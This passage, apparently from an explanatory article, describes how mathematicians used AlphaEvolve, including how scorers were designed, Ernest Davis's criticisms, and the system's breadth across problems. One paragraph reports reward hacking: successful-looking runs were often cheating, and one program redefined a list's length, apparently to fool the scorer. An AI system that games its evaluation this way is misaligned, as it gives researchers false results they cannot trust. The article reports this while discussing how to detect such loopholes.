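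Much of this work went into the scorer. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of an object with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in higher dimensions) as possible. Counting only the hyperplanes didn't show when six could almost be reduced to five. The mathematician asked for partial scores, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested counting the edges that five hyperplanes missed, with a high penalty for each. The mathematician also warned that slicing 99 per cent of the edges could be a very different problem from slicing them all.

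Exploits were also common. A participant said that when a run seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. In one experiment, a program created its own type of list and redefined its length, presumably because the scorer relied on that length.

The interface included an assistant that wrote the first version of each experiment and another that looked for known loopholes. Both used advice from the development team, whose experts had spent many months learning how to phrase problems. These experts had found, for example, that search mode worked better for kissing numbers than asking for the points directly. One participant said they would never have got anywhere if they'd had to write the code themselves.

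The participants published several papers from this work, including the one on Bruhat intervals. But the study had no comparison group using other tools. The mathematicians could also ask the developers for help and had no strict limits on computing, so others may find the same process slower and more expensive.

### Ernest Davis's criticisms and the case for breadth

In June 2025, Ernest Davis asked how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing lay behind AlphaEvolve's results. He pointed out that AlphaEvolve has many optional settings, and that finding the right ones might take a great deal of experience. He also objected that Google DeepMind had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems but described only the 13 on which it set records.

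Davis doubted that the records mattered much. Raising the lower bound on the kissing number from 592 to 593 closed only 0.36 per cent of the gap to the upper bound, though he granted that smaller gains have excited mathematicians. He found the earlier arrangement of 592 spheres more interesting because it came from Ganzhinov's general study of symmetry, which also produced records in other dimensions. He called the range of suitable problems remarkably narrow. Still, he was impressed that AlphaEvolve had succeeded on many more problems than FunSearch, using thousands of programs rather than millions.

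Georgiev and colleagues later answered some of this by reporting on all 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. The detailed cost experiments mostly concern the first autocorrelation inequality, so they provide little evidence about the cost of a hard problem.

The developers don't claim that only AlphaEvolve could have found these results. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of them in a few months. The developers instead emphasize AlphaEvolve's breadth. Setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours, and one team could work across analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. At three months each, the 23 improvements would have taken almost six years of expert work.

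The few hours of preparation don't include the time spent learning to use AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues say they got better at prompting with practice. The assistants now give outside users some of that experience, but users still have to know their own problem well enough to give good advice and recognize a false success.
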